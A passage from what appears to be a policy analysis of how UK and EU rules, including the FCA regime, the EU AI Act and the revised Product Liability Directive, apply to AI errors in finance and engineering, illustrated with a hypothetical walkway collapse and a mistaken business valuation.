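The FCA argues that existing rules can keep up with the technology. Professional Paraplanner's *Mills Review underlines importance of AI regulatory oversight* reports that the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, said "relying on the Consumer Duty and Senior Managers Regime" had been critical to keeping pace with change. Stephenson Harwood's *Agentic finance, the FCA and a brave new world* reports that Mills also concluded that the overall framework "remains sound", although CMS's *The Mills Review* notes his warning that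 more autonomous AI may put it under strain. The FCA's handbook already lists general points that the regulator considers when judging a manager, such as whether they took reasonable care over the available information and delegated to a suitable person.

The TSB case supports the FCA up to a point. The PRA did not need a special rule on moving computer systems to decide that a manager should question a supplier's letter. But its decision came almost five years after the failure, and AI developers replace their models many times in that period. The operations chief also can't learn from the decision whether 200 test cases are enough, how often to repeat them, or how many wrong recommendations staff must catch.

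Many firms don't want detailed rules either. QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services* reports that many participants in discussions with the Bank of England preferred regulators to share examples of good practice. In TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, some of the industry body's members wanted more clarity through non-binding examples based on specific scenarios, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem. A firm's interests may also differ from those of its managers, who can be fined personally if they misjudge what flexible rules require.

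The critics are right that managers need more help, but detailed scenarios would be better than a fixed number of tests. Two hundred cases might be too many for a tool that summarises meetings and far too few for one that releases payments. In each scenario, the FCA could describe an agent, the vendor's evidence, the bank's own tests and what the manager did next, then explain whether it would consider those steps reasonable. It could update the scenarios as AI changed, without rewriting the rules.

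## European Union: records, human oversight and liability for defective software

The European Union's AI Act, which covers almost every industry, requires logs, accuracy and human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk, but these duties will not start until December 2027. A separate law on defective products, the new Product Liability Directive, covers software sold from 9 December 2026. It lets a person injured by defective software claim compensation from its maker without proving that anyone was careless.

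### Which uses count as high-risk

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists high-risk uses in an annex. In finance, the main one is judging whether an individual is creditworthy, with an exception for fraud detection. In engineering, the main one is AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas and electricity. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift. Separate legislation covers aircraft, and EASA is preparing AI rules under it.

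The European Commission published draft guidelines on these categories in May 2026. Its web pages *Essential Services* and *Critical Infrastructure* give examples.

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person for a mortgage or consumer loan | Valuing the property that secures the loan |
| Producing a credit score that a phone company will use | Watching existing loans for signs of default |
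| Detecting heavy objects on weak bridges | Predicting when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |
| Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Forecasting demand for electricity |

Stock trading and premium credit cards are also outside, because the Commission does not consider them essential services, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026).

The high-risk rules therefore don't cover most of the work that reasoning models do in finance and engineering. A credit memo about a company isn't covered because it doesn't assess an individual. The infrastructure category covers systems that help to run a structure, such as a camera that spots overloaded lorries on a bridge. A program that sizes the bridge's beams helps to design it, so the program probably isn't high-risk, even if it miscalculates them.

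The boundary is also unclear in places. The Commission includes software that detects anomalies in electricity-grid data when it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but excludes it when an operator checks its findings. An operator might well check the findings and then use them to decide on a shutdown. The Commission also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances, although it accepts that a faulty forecast could affect the grid's stability. This exclusion fits poorly with an amendment of July 2026, which counts any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component.

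According to William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, the Act exempts systems on the list from the high-risk label if they only perform a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already finished. The Commission exempts a public-benefits chatbot that gives a case handler facts about an applicant, if the handler reviews them. By analogy, a model that only copies income from payslips for a loan officer might be exempt. Yet most of the failures in financial indicators that Yang, Zhu and colleagues examined began with wrong data, so the exemption could cover the step that most needs checking.

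### Who has to do what

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a deployer.

| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging and keeps any logs it controls | Keeps any logs it controls |
| Accuracy and robustness | Achieves an appropriate level and declares it in the instructions | Follows the instructions and supplies relevant, representative data |
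| Human oversight | Gives people the means to understand, override and stop the system | Assigns people with the competence, training and authority to use those means |
| Failures | Corrects or withdraws the system | Suspends use if there is a risk and reports serious incidents |

Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must record events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its daily operation. The Act doesn't specify that they must include prompts, retrieved documents or written reasoning. In the previous section's example, an agent refused a customer after recording her weekly income as monthly. A log of final decisions would contain only the refusal, but a reviewer could find the error if the log also kept the extracted income with a link to the payslip.

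Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Providers that are financial institutions must keep them with their other regulatory records (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*). The six-month minimum also applies to deployers (appliedAI Institute, *Record keeping*).

The AI Act sets no minimum accuracy. A provider could declare that its system agrees with expert assessors 95% of the time, but a bank using it would still have to check whether that holds for its own applicants. Robustness includes handling errors and inconsistencies, such as two payslips that give different salaries.

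The oversight duty requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. This is welcome, but training did not fully protect the doctors studied by Qazi and colleagues from that bias. Neither the provider nor the company using the system has to measure how many errors the overseers catch, so a bank could meet the staffing requirement with reviewers who approve nearly everything.

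A deployer can also become a provider. A bank that uses a general office assistant to score loan applicants, for example, has changed the system's purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original supplier to give the new provider technical documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing.

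However, the supplier is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of general assistants have a strong incentive to include this prohibition in their terms. A bank that ignored it would have all the provider's duties but no right under this rule to the supplier's help.

The position is better when a company builds a high-risk system on a model it has bought for that purpose. The two companies must agree in writing what information, access and assistance the supplier will give, and breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. Free, open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models.

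### When the duties start

The duties on logs, accuracy and oversight were due to apply to credit scoring and infrastructure from 2 August 2026. The July regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 but left them almost unchanged. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. Machinery now follows its own legislation, which must include equivalent AI requirements by the same date.

Older systems get further relief. If a provider sells the first unit of a credit-scoring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. This spares companies from recertifying products that already work, but it also gives them a reason not to redesign an old system when a redesign would make it more accurate. Providers that build on language models may benefit less, because they tend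 to replace the underlying model often, which could well count as a significant change.

Late technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. The Act uses general terms such as "appropriate" accuracy, and standards are supposed to turn them into tests and procedures. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. In July 2026 the legislators still described the standards as delayed, and told the Commission to have them and other guidance ready in time. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

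The Commission's guidelines on high-risk uses are still listed as a draft on its web page on infrastructure, and even the final version will not bind the courts. Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless expects national authorities to follow them (*EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*).

### When software is a defective product

EU law has made manufacturers liable for defective products since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. Directive 2024/2853 settles this by covering software inside a device, software sold separately, online services and AI systems (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). It treats the developer as the manufacturer and exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

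Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work; and loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally. Property damage of any amount now qualifies (Covington, 2025).

A claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be very hard without access to the software, so courts can help in two ways.

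A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

The court must also presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to produce;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
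- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

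Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and several will probably be late. One state had adopted its law by about January, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia and Lithuania were among the states with published drafts by June. In mid-year, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* listed Austria, Bulgaria and Estonia as still preparing bills and reported no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

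If a member state is late in transposing the directive, claimants there normally can't enforce it directly against a private company. Courts would have to apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they could. The national laws will also differ somewhat once passed. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that the drafts differ on how much evidence courts can order parties to disclose, compensation for non-material harm, and whether a manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time.

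### A collapse that injures someone

Suppose an engineering firm buys an AI design program in 2027 and uses it to design a 6 m walkway beam with ends that are free to rotate. The program models the ends as fixed, the error described in the section on structural calculations, and calculates a maximum bending moment of 30 kNm instead of 45 kNm. The engineer adds a margin of 30%, so the beam can resist 39 kNm. Four years later, a crowd puts the full load on the walkway, which collapses and breaks a visitor's leg.

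The visitor has suffered a personal injury, so the directive can cover her claim. The program is a product, although the walkway, as part of a building, is not. She can claim against the program's developer, and against the supplier of the underlying language model if the model was a defective component. She doesn't have to show that either was careless. The engineer provided a service, so a claim against the engineer would depend on national law.

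Her expert finds that the beam was too weak and that the calculation assumed fixed ends. That should make the claim plausible enough for a disclosure order. The expert then runs the original request 200 times on the same version of the program, and it assumes fixed ends in 14 of them (7%). Nobody can explain why the model does this. If the court decides that complexity makes full proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect and its link to the collapse are likely.

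The developer's best argument is that the program wasn't defective, because it came with instructions for engineers to check every result. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and people may expect less of a drafting aid than of a program advertised as producing finished designs. But if the program was defective, the engineer's failure to notice the error would not reduce the developer's liability to the visitor. The contract with the engineering firm couldn't limit that liability either.

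The developer might also argue that the calculation was information, which is not a product. In *Krone*, a 2021 case, a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and one reader had a toxic reaction. The EU Court of Justice ruled that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The visitor could reply that her complaint is about the software that produced the wrong model of the beam, and that the new directive expressly covers software. This seems the better argument, but no court has yet decided it under the new rules.

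If the collapse also wrecked a shop, the company that owned it could not recover its repair costs under the directive, because only individuals can claim. The visitor could recover her medical costs and lost wages, because they result from her injury.

### A valuation that loses money

Suppose an investor uses an AI service that makes the valuation error from the first section. The service reads 3% growth as 5% and values the business at €333 million instead of €200 million. The investor buys 0.1% of the business for €333,000. The stake is worth €200,000, so he has overpaid by €133,000.

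The directive doesn't cover this loss, because nobody was hurt and no property or data was damaged. Lawyers call it pure economic loss. It is excluded even though the software may be just as faulty as the design program, and the link between the error and the loss may be easier to prove. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, which are liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

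The investor would have to look elsewhere:

- **Contract.** He could claim that the service fell short of what the provider promised, but the terms may put the risk on him. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses of its AI agent with the client. If he is a consumer, a court can strike out an unfair term.
- **Consumer law on digital services.** This can give him a price reduction or let him end the contract. Getting back a €50 subscription would not help much, and EU law leaves compensation for the €133,000 to national law.
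- **Negligence.** He would have to prove fault. Some countries, such as Germany, also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.
- **Financial regulation.** If the provider gave him personal investment advice, it had to assess whether the investment suited him. A tool that only reports a valuation may not be giving advice.

### Which records would decide each case

| Question | Collapse | Valuation |
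|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask for? | The engineer's original request for ends free to rotate | The accounts and any growth rate the investor supplied |
| Where did the error enter? | The model of the beam with fixed ends | The 5%, with the document and page it came from |
| What did people do next? | The engineer's approval of the drawing | The warnings he saw and the time of his order |
| Can an expert repeat the run? | The exact version, settings and prompt | The same, with the data as it stood that day |

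Without the engineer's original request, the developer could say that the engineer asked for fixed ends. Running the program again would not settle this, because a model that makes the mistake 7% of the time may or may not have made it in the original run. For conventional software, a repeat run would be much stronger evidence. The investor has a similar problem if he might have typed 5% himself.

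The AI Act would probably not require either log, since neither system appears to be high-risk. Even if it did, its six-month minimum for keeping logs would be far too short. The walkway fell after four years, and the directive generally allows claims for up to ten years after a product goes on sale, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear. A developer that had deleted its logs after six months would have no logs to disclose. The court might then be unable to presume a defect from a failure to disclose, and the visitor would have to rely on the presumption for complex cases.

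An engineering firm should therefore keep its own copy of the request, the model of the structure and the results for as long as someone could sue over the building. An investor should save the valuation with its sources before buying. If the provider is a regulated investment firm, it must already keep records of its services and transactions for at least five years, but those records might not show where the 5% came from.

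### The withdrawn directive and the case against more liability

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

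On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring back the withdrawn proposal for AI liability rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the July amendments, said the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm from their models, as other manufacturers are for their products. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Socialist member Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal left, including how to divide responsibility among the companies behind an AI system.

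Kokalari makes a good argument against writing a second set of safety duties before the first has started to apply, but it is a weaker answer to people who have suffered losses. Fines under the AI Act go to public funds, not to the injured visitor or the investor, and neither of the AI systems in their cases seems to fall under the high-risk rules.

Software companies also object to the Product Liability Directive itself. They fear that its presumptions will in practice make them prove that a complicated system was not defective, and that claimants will use disclosure to obtain trade secrets. The directive's safeguards partly address these concerns. A claimant must show a plausible case before the court orders disclosure and a likely one before it applies a presumption based on complexity, and the court can keep secrets confidential. A developer with good logs is also well placed to rebut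 a weak claim, but keeping them for ten years costs money, which will burden a small company more than a large one.

Reviving the 2022 proposal would not help the investor much. Its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and for other AI it let a court presume a causal link only if the court found that link excessively difficult to prove. He would still have to prove that the provider was at fault, and the national law would have to allow compensation for lost money.
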